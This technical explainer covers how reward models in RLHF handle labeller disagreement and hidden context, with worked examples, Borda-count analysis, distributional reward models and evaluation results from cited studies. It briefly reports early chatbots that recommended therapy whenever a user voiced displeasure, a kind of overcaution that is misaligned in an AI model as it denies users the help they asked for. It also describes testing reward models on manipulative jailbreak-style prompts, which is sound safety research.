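# What a reward model should learn when a labeller's unstated reason flips a preference

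## What a reward model sees when a person compares two answers

A reward model is a machine learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and says which answer is better. They then use its scores to train the AI system, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method became widely known after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), it works partly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Language models now make many of the judgments that people used to make, but the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

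The labeller, the person who compares the answers, usually has reasons that nobody writes down. A beginner and an experienced programmer may want different explanations of the same code, and the comparison doesn't record which of them the labeller was or had in mind. Sometimes a change in the unstated reason would flip the preference, so that the other answer wins even though the prompt and both answers stay the same. A developer who wants one score per answer has to decide what that score should mean in such a case.

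### From a comparison to a score

A training example normally holds three pieces of text: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. The reward model trained on these pairs was a language model with its final layer replaced so that it produced a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of predicting the next word.

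To get from "this one is better" to a number, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. Under this assumption, the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Equivalently, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that labellers prefer A. If they prefer A 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, about 1.39. A 99% preference gives a gap of about 4.6.

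Training finds these gaps by adjusting the reward model to minimise a loss. For one comparison the loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far above the rejected one. Suppose many labels exist for one pair and 80% of them favour A. Writing d for the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.8, which is zero at d = ln 4, so training settles on that gap. Without the 20% of labels that favour B, training would keep widening the gap.

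Only differences between scores affect the model's predictions. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

Labellers often report how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) asked them to move a slider from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). Most developers reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training. Meta used the strength of preference in an extra loss term for Llama 2, then dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

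The gap of 1.39 therefore comes from how often A wins. The Bradley–Terry model treats that frequency as a sign of how much better A is, on the theory that people waver more when two answers are close in quality. But an 80% preference could come either from labellers who each pick A four times in five, or from a group in which four labellers in five always pick A and the fifth always picks B. Both groups produce the same data and the same scores. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two groups, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, to save money.

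Labellers often disagree in this kind of data. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, by Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, puts typical agreement at about 65%. For comparison, two people drawn at random from a group that splits 80 to 20 would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The reported rates are averages over easy and hard comparisons, so some pairs of answers must divide people much more evenly.

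### Hidden context and its sources

Hadfield-Menell (2023) used summarisation to illustrate this problem in the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*. Standard training assumes that a preference between two summaries depends only on their quality, but it may also depend on many things about the labeller. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these things hidden context, which they define as any information that affects the labels but that the reward model does not receive as input.

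Their formal version gives each answer a value u(a, z) that depends on the answer a and on the context z. Within one context, the labeller picks whichever answer has the higher value, and a tie is a coin toss. All the variation in the labels then comes from variation in the context. Leaving ties aside:

P(A preferred to B) = the probability of a context z in which u(A, z) > u(B, z)

The reward model has to fit these labels with a score r(a) that doesn't depend on z, so training pools labels across contexts. It does this according to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

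Siththaranjan and colleagues list four broad sources of hidden context: facts the labeller can observe but the AI system cannot, labels collected for different objectives, people with different preferences, and noisy or irrational choices. A somewhat finer division makes particular experiments easier to follow.

One source is the labeller's expertise, which determines what faults the labeller can notice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A specialist reading the same pair would catch the mistake and might choose the more hesitant answer. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, and Lambert's instructions suggested light research or skipping. Such rules remove some uninformed labels, but a record of only the winner and loser doesn't show how much the remaining labellers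 knew.

A choice between two answers can also matter more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose developer asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

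A labeller's preference can also depend on where they imagine the answer will be used, which the prompt rarely reveals. Toxic text does harm when it comes from a customer-service chatbot, but the same text may be useful to someone building a toxicity filter. Ouyang and colleagues originally asked labellers to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs.

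Labellers' preferences also depend on their instructions, which can change. OpenAI gave priority to helpfulness during training, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same labeller could therefore prefer an answer that complied with a dangerous request during training, but choose the alternative in the final evaluations.

Lasting taste is the set of preferences a person keeps across tasks and settings, such as a liking for short answers. The InstructGPT team tested how much it mattered who did the labelling by splitting the labellers into five groups, training reward models on four groups and using them to predict the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out group and 72.4% for labellers whose data the models had trained on. This small drop is weak evidence against differences in taste, because each group contained several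 people whose individual leanings could cancel out.

Finally, some labels are plain error. People misread, get tired or click the wrong button. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent this as random noise added to the value of each answer, which makes error one more kind of hidden context. Real error may not be so random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often respond without holding any opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the task. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, which would be surprising if mistakes simply cancelled out.

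None of these causes is visible in the finished dataset. The label reduces a many-sided judgment to a single signal, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that a reward model may then pick up superficial patterns, such as a preference for longer or more polite answers. Researchers would have to study the comparisons further to find out which causes divide labellers.

### The labeller's situation and the user's situation

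Some hidden context concerns the labeller, such as their knowledge, their taste and being paid for the work. Some concerns a user whom the labeller has never met and has to imagine. The two are easy to confuse because both show up in the reward model's training data only through the labeller's choice between A and B.

OpenAI's contractors had to infer the intent of the user who wrote the prompt, and to skip the item if the task was very unclear. They usually hadn't written the prompt themselves, and they couldn't see the context in which anyone would read the answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller's idea of what the user meant could be wrong. Lambert's 2023 instructions instead told labellers to choose the answer they "personally find more useful". A doctor might well choose a technical answer to a medical question under Lambert's instructions, but should choose a plain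 one under OpenAI's if the prompt reads as though a worried layperson wrote it.

Pitis and colleagues formally describe the imagined user as someone who has an intent and writes a prompt to express it, though many intents can lead to the same prompt. The labeller infers an intent, or more often a range of intents, from the prompt and chooses the answer that serves it better. Two labellers with the same knowledge and taste can therefore disagree only because they imagined different users. The best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the best answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives. A prompt that leaves out such information is underspecified.

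*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) offers some indirect evidence on how well outsiders make such guesses. It compares the emotions that writers reported for their own posts with the emotions that outside labellers read into them. Agreement was low to fair, though it improved when the labeller and the writer were demographically similar. Language models did better than the human labellers. Recognising emotion in a post differs from recognising intent in a prompt, but both require a stranger to infer the writer's state of mind from a short text.

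Having the same person write the prompt and label the answers could avoid the guesswork. Lambert lists whether to do this as an open question, because people who judge answers to their own prompts may reward an AI system for agreeing with them.

Whether the labeller's own situation should influence the label depends on the labeller's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles, in which labellers extend the designers' judgment, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have their own authority as representatives of the population. Personal taste is a nuisance if labellers are applying the designers' standards, but it is much of what a developer would want to collect if they represent the public.

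### A drug-dose example

Suppose a user asks an AI system for the dose of a drug and gives no other details. Answer A is a bare technical figure, and Answer B is a plain explanation with warnings. Four in five labellers picture a clinician asking, and one in five pictures a parent. Each labeller chooses the answer that is worth more to the person they picture. The values in this invented case are as follows:

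| Person the labeller pictures | Share of labellers | Value of A | Value of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 4 in 5 | 1 | 0 | A is better |
| Parent | 1 in 5 | −9 | 0 | B is better |

The labels record which answer won, and not by how much.

Developers can respond to the missing context in three main ways. Marginalisation means learning one score, or one spread of scores, for each answer, averaged over the hidden context. Context elicitation means asking the labeller to state the context, or stating it in the task, and giving it to the reward model as input. With a clarifying question, the AI system asks the user for the context before answering, in this case whether they are a clinician or a parent.

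## Helpfulness and harmlessness labels pooled in one dataset

HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless") is a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. Labellers judged helpfulness in some comparisons and harm in the rest, as instructed. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and counted more than 200 models trained with it. A reward model that learns from all the labels together has to average over the two instructions, so HH-RLHF is a practical example of marginalisation.

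### How the instruction became hidden context

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the labels. Labellers chatted with a language model that offered two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or for help with a piece of work, and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so the answer they did not choose counts as the winner. The dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons (roughly 73% of the total) and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

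Anthropic mostly let labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When its researchers judged a sample of the same comparisons, they agreed with the labellers only about 63% of the time.

A reward model receives the prompt and the answer but not the labeller's instruction, and this hidden context can easily flip a preference. If a user asks for help with a burglary, clear directions may be more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. The two instructions overlap a little, because Anthropic also told labellers in its helpfulness guidelines that the AI should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests.

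Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness labels by training reward models on one kind and testing them on the other. The models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, because they had learned preferences that the other instruction reverses.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels did well on both, and large models handled the mixture best. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness labels from 1 to 10, the smallest model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost 1.5%. They suggest that such a model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the answer by the matching standard.

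In the original dataset, the prompt often indicates which instruction the labeller was given, because labellers wrote their own prompts to suit the task. Chehbouni and colleagues found conversations about cooking, history and holidays in the helpfulness part, and about digital piracy, relationships and alcohol in the harmlessness part. The only topic the two parts shared was the interaction between the person and the AI system.

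Even so, some early chatbots that Anthropic trained with the mixture recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think training had pushed too hard on harmlessness, where a simple refusal already earns a very good score, and not hard enough on helpfulness. They partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

### Why training ranks answers by Borda count

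If the prompt gave no clue to whether the labeller was told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, the reward model could learn only a marginal probability, averaged over the two instructions. A detailed but harmful answer might win under every helpfulness label and lose under every harmlessness label. With HH-RLHF's mix of 73% helpfulness labels and 27% harmlessness labels, that answer would win 73% of the time and its score would lead by ln(73/27), or about 0.99. With an even mix, it would have no lead. Its score would therefore depend on how many labels Anthropic collected under each instruction, which is unrelated to how much harm the answer does.

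With three or more answers, the averaging works like an election under the Borda count, in which average win rates decide the order. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues starts from the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at its lowest point. This gives one equation for each answer a:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), adding up over every other answer c

Here p(a, c) is the share of labels that favour a over c. The right side is the expected number of wins for a when it is compared once with each other answer, and the left side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts. Comparing a with itself as well adds a half to both sides. The left side is then the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with more expected wins must have a higher score.

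To see how this differs from majority voting, suppose five labellers rank three answers. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. But B has the highest average win rate, because everyone prefers it to C, so training puts B first. Solving the three equations gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. The reward model then predicts that 58% of labellers prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first.

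Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. In this case, the three labellers who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A in first place with 60%.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. HH-RLHF is far from meeting these assumptions. Its labellers usually saw only two answers at each turn, so a reward model has to generalize from one conversation to others. The theorem is better read as a description of the training method's target than as a forecast of any particular score.

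### When the ranking matches expected utility

A developer would often prefer to rank answers by expected utility, which is an answer's average value across contexts, weighted by how likely each context is. Hidden context makes an answer's value vary around this average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training produces the same ranking as expected utility if this variation is independent from one answer to the next and follows the same distribution for every answer (their Theorem 3.2). The distribution must also allow small differences between answers, as a bell curve does.

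Lapses of attention might roughly meet this condition, since a tired labeller may misjudge any answer by a similar amount. A labelling instruction doesn't meet it, because switching from the helpfulness task to the harmlessness task greatly changes the value of detailed help with a crime but hardly changes the value of a soup recipe.

The drug-dose example fails the condition too. Training gives A, the bare figure, a lead of 1.39 over B, the plain explanation. But the expected utilities favour B, because of the parent's large loss:

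Expected utility of A = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.0

Expected utility of B = 0

Now suppose the parent's loss is −1 instead of −9. Labellers who picture a parent still choose B and everyone else still chooses A, so every label stays the same. But A's expected utility is now 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6, which makes A the better single answer. The better answer changes at a loss of −4, and the labels don't show whether the parent's loss is above or below that.

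Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method of learning from comparisons alone can always recover the order of expected utilities, even with unlimited data (Theorem 3.4). Their proof uses a pair of cases much like these two. Because both cases produce the same labels, any such method ranks the options the same way in both, and that ranking is wrong in one of them.

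The majority favours the worse answer in the example with the loss of −9, but training can also misrank answers when the majority favours the better one. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case of three answers whose expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. In every pair, a majority prefers the answer with the higher expected utility. But training ranks the second answer above the first, because the second beats the third 90% of the time, while the first beats the third only 60% of the time.

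Borda count ignores the size of each person's gain or loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its percentile among the available answers within each context, averaged across contexts. An answer that the parent ranks last therefore counts the same whether it is terrible or slightly disappointing. This has the advantage of limiting the influence of people with extreme preferences, and the researchers warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. In the drug example, though, the person with the extreme preference could come to serious harm.

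Numerical ratings would preserve the missing information. If labellers rated the value of each answer instead of choosing between two, ordinary least-squares regression would converge on A's expected utility of −1.0. But clinicians and parents would have to use the same scale, which is hard to expect of people who rate answers quickly and for pay.

Anthropic's interface let labellers show roughly how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences and gave all the remaining comparisons equal weight.

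HH-RLHF has no labels for the severity of harm either. Chehbouni and colleagues found that some labellers in the harmlessness task had asked about alphabet soup while others had asked about violent crime. They also read about 4,200 of the winning answers from this part of the dataset. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or usefully explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model gave no useful reply, for example by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had won because the alternative was worse. A reward model trained on such data gets the same label for the less harmful of two bad answers as for a good refusal.

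### Reward models that output a spread of scores

Since one number can't represent the disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. This distribution should reflect how the answer's score varies with the hidden context. It doesn't represent uncertainty from too little data, so it needn't narrow as labels accumulate.

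They built two versions. The mean-and-variance version describes each answer by a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The predicted chance that A wins is the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than a random draw from B's:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, plays the same role as σ in the Bradley–Terry model. If A's mean is 1 point higher, A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% of the time when both are 2. The model can therefore account for split labels by widening the spreads as well as by moving the means closer. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner.

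The categorical version replaces each answer's bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. To calculate the probability that A beats B, it adds up the probabilities of every combination in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the winner's probability.

Either version yields a measure of how much hidden context matters across a whole dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow r-squared from regression:

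r² = (variance of the mean scores across answers) / (variance of the mean scores across answers + average variance within an answer's spread)

A value of 1 means that the prompt and answer account for all the variation in scores. At 0.53, hidden context accounts for 47% of the variation under the model.

The researchers first tried the method on an artificial problem. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, and each higher option was worth either double its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. The option 0.9 therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 but a Borda count of only 0.5, while the option 0.7 has a Borda count of 0.8. A standard reward model followed the Borda count and so favoured the safe options, while the distributional models correctly showed wide spreads for options above 0.8.

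### Tests on relabelled data

Siththaranjan and colleagues then turned to HH-RLHF, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight language model. In their first attempt, reward models inferred the instruction from the type of prompt and applied the matching standard, much as Anthropic's researchers had suspected. To hide the instruction, the team had GPT-3.5, OpenAI's language model, relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite instruction. Under the original instruction, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had.

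They trained both versions of the distributional reward model on the helpfulness labels, on the harmlessness labels, and on the two combined. The resulting r-squared values were:

| Training labels | Mean-and-variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without any information that the labels came from two instructions. The fall in score from one row to another is more informative than any single score, because the categorical model scored 0.53 on harmlessness labels alone and the mean-and-variance model scored the same on the combined labels. A developer who had trained only one model on one dataset couldn't tell from a score of 0.53 whether two instructions were involved. The researchers had arranged the data to make the effect visible, so the fall would probably be smaller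 on HH-RLHF as Anthropic released it.

In the second test, the researchers checked whether the spread could help a reward model avoid rewarding harmful answers. They used 187 prompts that people had designed to manipulate chatbots into misbehaving. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one, and the researchers counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often the model's scores matched labellers' preferences in ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

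For the distributional models, they tried reducing each answer's spread of scores to either the mean or the 1% quantile, the value that the answer's score should fall below only 1% of the time. Scoring by a low quantile is cautious because it penalises answers with wide spreads.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer wins | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
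| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained only on harmlessness labels was very safe, but it was no better than chance at judging ordinary answers. Combining the labels restored most of the accuracy, but harmful answers then won a quarter of the time. Learning a spread didn't help by itself, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, which lowered the scores of harmful answers because the two kinds of label disagreed about them.

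Harmful answers won 47 of the 187 comparisons under the standard model and 25 under the cautious categorical one. That is a large improvement, but the test was small. It also measured only the reward models' scores, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with either model.

Anthropic knew which instruction each label was based on, so a developer using HH-RLHF has simpler options. They can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine the scores, or include the instruction in the input to a context-aware reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues reply that many datasets don't record the context. For instance, labellers who read the same instruction differently are in effect following different, unrecorded instructions.

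### What a spread of scores leaves out

We can tell from a wide spread that people would disagree about an answer, but not who would want it. In the drug example, a cautious score might put the plain explanation first. That would protect the parent, but it would give the clinicians, who are four in five users, the answer that is less useful to them. The impossibility result also still applies. The labels are the same whether the parent's loss is −9 or −1, so a distributional reward model would give the same cautious ranking in both cases, and that ranking would be wrong in one of them.

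Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that separate spreads also fail to track the same labeller from one step to the next. Suppose an AI system takes two steps, and each possible step is worth 1 to one of two equal-sized groups and 0 to the other. Every step then has the same spread. Two steps that favour the first group leave the second with nothing, while one step for each group leaves both with 1. A model that stores a separate spread for each step can't tell the fair sequence from the unfair one, because it doesn't record whether the same people lost both times.

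Their alternative, Pareto-optimal preference learning, keeps a set of reward functions in the hope of including one that fits each group of labellers. It begins with random candidates and treats each comparison as a test, which a candidate passes by scoring the preferred answer higher. The algorithm shuffles the comparisons and goes through them in order, discarding the candidates that fail. If every remaining candidate fails a comparison, the algorithm keeps them all and moves on. It stops when one candidate is left or the comparisons run out. Repeating this with new shuffles produces a varied set of survivors, because a different comparison comes first each time. The algorithm then makes small random changes to the survivors and starts another round.

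The name comes from economics, where an outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if the labels contain no errors, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal with respect to the pooled comparisons. A search for Pareto-optimal policies should therefore be able to find one for every group, even if no one records which group each labeller belongs to.

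Pareto-optimal preference learning worked well in tasks with several steps. In one simulation, an agent had to reach a goal through either of two doors, and each group of simulated labellers preferred a different door. The method found a suitable policy for each group, while a rival method served only one of them. In another experiment, the researchers still needed a few extra comparisons from a group, equal to 2% of the training data, to identify its reward function. The method produces a set with a suitable option for each group, but a developer needs information about the user to choose from it.

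The method helped less on the 187 manipulative prompts. Harmful answers won 17.6% of the time when the researchers averaged the scores across the set, and 15.0% when they used the 10th percentile. The cautious categorical model lowered this to 13.4% with almost the same helpfulness accuracy, though it used the stricter 1% quantile. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that identity matters less for single replies, where the risk of an answer depends only on its own spread of values.

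The labeller's identity still affects how a model learns that spread. The same labeller judges both answers in a comparison, but the formula for a distributional reward model draws the two scores independently. If one group rated both answers highly and another rated both poorly, but everyone slightly preferred A, the labels would be unanimous, and nothing in them would lead the model to learn the wide spread in each answer's scores.

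Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about learning a spread from comparisons. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, they prove that many combinations of means and spreads in the mean-and-variance model predict exactly the same labels. For example, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves every predicted win rate unchanged.

Doubling everything doesn't change r-squared or the order of answers under a low quantile, so this ambiguity doesn't affect the two uses that Siththaranjan and colleagues made of the spread. A more damaging ambiguity arises when a prompt has only two answers. In the drug example, an 80% win rate requires A's mean to exceed B's by 0.84 if the combined standard deviation, √(s(A)² + s(B)²), is 1. The model could fit the labels by assigning nearly all of that spread to A. A's 1% quantile would then be about 1.5 points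 below B's score, and cautious scoring would choose B. Assigning the spread to B would fit the labels equally well, but cautious scoring would then choose A. Only what the model has learned from other prompts can determine how it divides the spread.

Fang and colleagues propose determining the means and spreads with anchors, which are labels that judge a single answer against two set standards, such as whether it is at least tolerable and whether it is good. Suppose the standards correspond to scores of 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the lower one and a 50% chance of passing the higher one. Only one bell curve fits both probabilities, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so the researchers generated them with an existing reward model and with language models acting as judges.

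They trained reward models on four datasets with several labels per comparison. Without anchors, the mean-and-variance model performed about as well as a Bradley–Terry model. Trained on one of the datasets, for example, it reached 73.2% accuracy on a standard benchmark, against 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, and its means and spreads were strongly correlated. Adding anchors raised accuracy to between 78.4% and 82.1% and weakened the correlation. On a second benchmark, however, one of the anchored versions trained on the same data reached 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

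Results from the anchored models also support caution. When Fang and colleagues used one to pick the best of several candidate answers, lower quantiles led to better picks, as scored by a separate reward model. It is less clear how much of the overall improvement came from pinning down the spread, because the anchor labels also carried new information about quality from capable AI systems, and the main comparison didn't include a Bradley–Terry model given the same information.

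In the drug example, that extra information would be useful if it came from the labellers. Asking each labeller whether the bare figure could seriously harm the person they had in mind would help to distinguish a parent's loss of −9 from a loss of −1. The reward model could then score the better single answer higher, but it would still have no information about whether a clinician or a parent was asking.

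## Labellers who write their own prompts

The people who labelled HH-RLHF also wrote its prompts, so their instructions affected both what they asked and which response they preferred. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a different problem from ordinary disagreement between labellers, one that recording the missing context doesn't always solve.

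In one example, a medical expert trying out a chatbot is likely to ask niche questions and prefer answers full of jargon. Answers with jargon therefore tend to win when the question is niche. A reward model could learn that niche questions call for jargon, even though the jargon won because experts were asking. When the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, nobody has to guess what the user wanted, but each kind of prompt also becomes tied to one kind of labeller.

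### What a labeller would have chosen

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem exactly using the idea of potential outcomes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from correlations. In a drug trial, each patient has one outcome with the drug and another without it, and doctors observe only one of the two. Similarly, each labeller has a label they would give to any comparison, including those they never see, but the dataset records these labels only for the prompts that the labeller wrote.

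This leaves a gap between two probabilities:

What the developer wants: P(a labeller would prefer A if given prompt x), across all labellers

What the data show: P(a labeller prefers A), among those who wrote prompt x

The two probabilities are equal if the labellers' choice of prompts is unrelated to their preferences. They can differ if there is a confounder, something that affects both the choice of prompts and the preferences, as expertise does here.

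Suppose there are as many experts as laypeople, and everyone writes the same number of prompts. Whatever the question, experts prefer the technical answer 90% of the time and laypeople 20% of the time. But nine in ten of the experts' questions are niche, and nine in ten of the laypeople's are everyday ones.

| Preference for the technical answer | Niche question | Everyday question |
|---|---|---|
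| Experts | 90% | 90% |
| Laypeople | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone, when labellers write their own prompts | 83% | 27% |
| Everyone, when labellers get prompts at random | 55% | 55% |

The 83% comes from 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the technical answer would score about 1.6 higher than the other answer on niche questions and about 1.0 lower on everyday ones. Yet nobody's preference depended on the type of question. If the parent of a child with a rare disease asked a niche question, the reward model would strongly favour an answer that such a person usually doesn't want.

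This error also requires experts and laypeople to write different mixes of questions. If both groups wrote the same mix, the reward model would still learn an average that suits neither, as in the drug-dose example, where every labeller judged the same prompt. But that average would be 55% for both types of question, so the difference between people would not appear in the reward model as a difference between questions.

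The 83% forecast is correct if the system's eventual users resemble the labellers, because nine in ten niche questions will then come from experts. It becomes wrong when the mix of users changes, for example when a company opens a specialist tool to the public. Even if the mix stays the same, it is a poor forecast for the one in ten who are laypeople.

Ordinary tests can easily miss this kind of failure, because the test data usually contain the same correlations as the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in which a simulated robot had to feed a person with a spoon. The learned reward picked the better of two attempts 97.6% of the time on test data. But the spoon had nearly always approached from the front, and the reward favoured movement in that direction over closeness to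 the mouth. A robot trained to maximise this reward tended to carry the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and it succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The misleading correlation came from the robot's movements, not the labellers, but a confounded reward model could pass a standard accuracy test in the same way.

In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people judged answers to their own prompts, 11% of the estimated links between a demographic group and a topic were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. For instance, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. But *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also reports that 84% of the neighbourhoods of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. Expertise probably affects what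 people ask more than age or ethnicity does, since a layperson may not know enough to ask an expert's question.

### Why recording the context may not be enough

If the developer in the medical example records whether each labeller is an expert, it can estimate the two groups' preferences separately and, if it wants an average, weight the groups equally. For niche questions this gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%, which is what random assignment would have given.

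The correction works only because laypeople wrote a tenth of the niche questions. Causal inference requires overlap, meaning that every context must have some chance of occurring with every kind of prompt. If experts asked only niche questions and laypeople asked only everyday ones, the data would show a 90% preference for the technical answer on niche questions and 20% on everyday ones. This could be because experts like jargon, or because everyone likes jargon in answers to niche questions. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, but for a layperson with a niche question the first predicts 20% and the second predicts 90%. More data of the same kind could not distinguish them, even if every labeller's expertise were recorded.

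HH-RLHF comes close to this extreme because its two kinds of prompt barely overlap in topic. Giving the labeller's instruction to a context-aware reward model would add little to what the model can infer from the prompt, and nothing in the data would show how a labeller told to judge harm would compare two soup recipes.

### Loosening the link between prompt and objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much overlap matters by adding counterfactual labels to HH-RLHF. Each counterfactual label records which response is preferred under the objective the original labeller was not using, so a helpfulness prompt could come with a harmlessness label and vice versa. They used a parameter, ρ, to control how closely the labeller's objective tracked the type of prompt. At ρ = 1, helpfulness prompts come only with helpfulness labels and harmlessness prompts only with harmlessness labels. Lower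 values add more mismatched examples to the training data.

They compared three reward models, all of which received the labeller's true objective:

- The base model takes the objective as an extra input to a single network.
- The multihead model processes the text in a shared network and then has a separate output, or head, for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a second network that tries to guess the objective from the shared network's internal representation of the text. Training penalises the shared network when the guess succeeds, which pushes it to discard clues about the type of prompt.

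The important test used examples that broke the link, with the labeller's objective at odds with the type of prompt.

| Reward model | Accuracy at ρ = 1 | Accuracy at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| Multihead | 53.8% | 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 53.5% | 63.7% |

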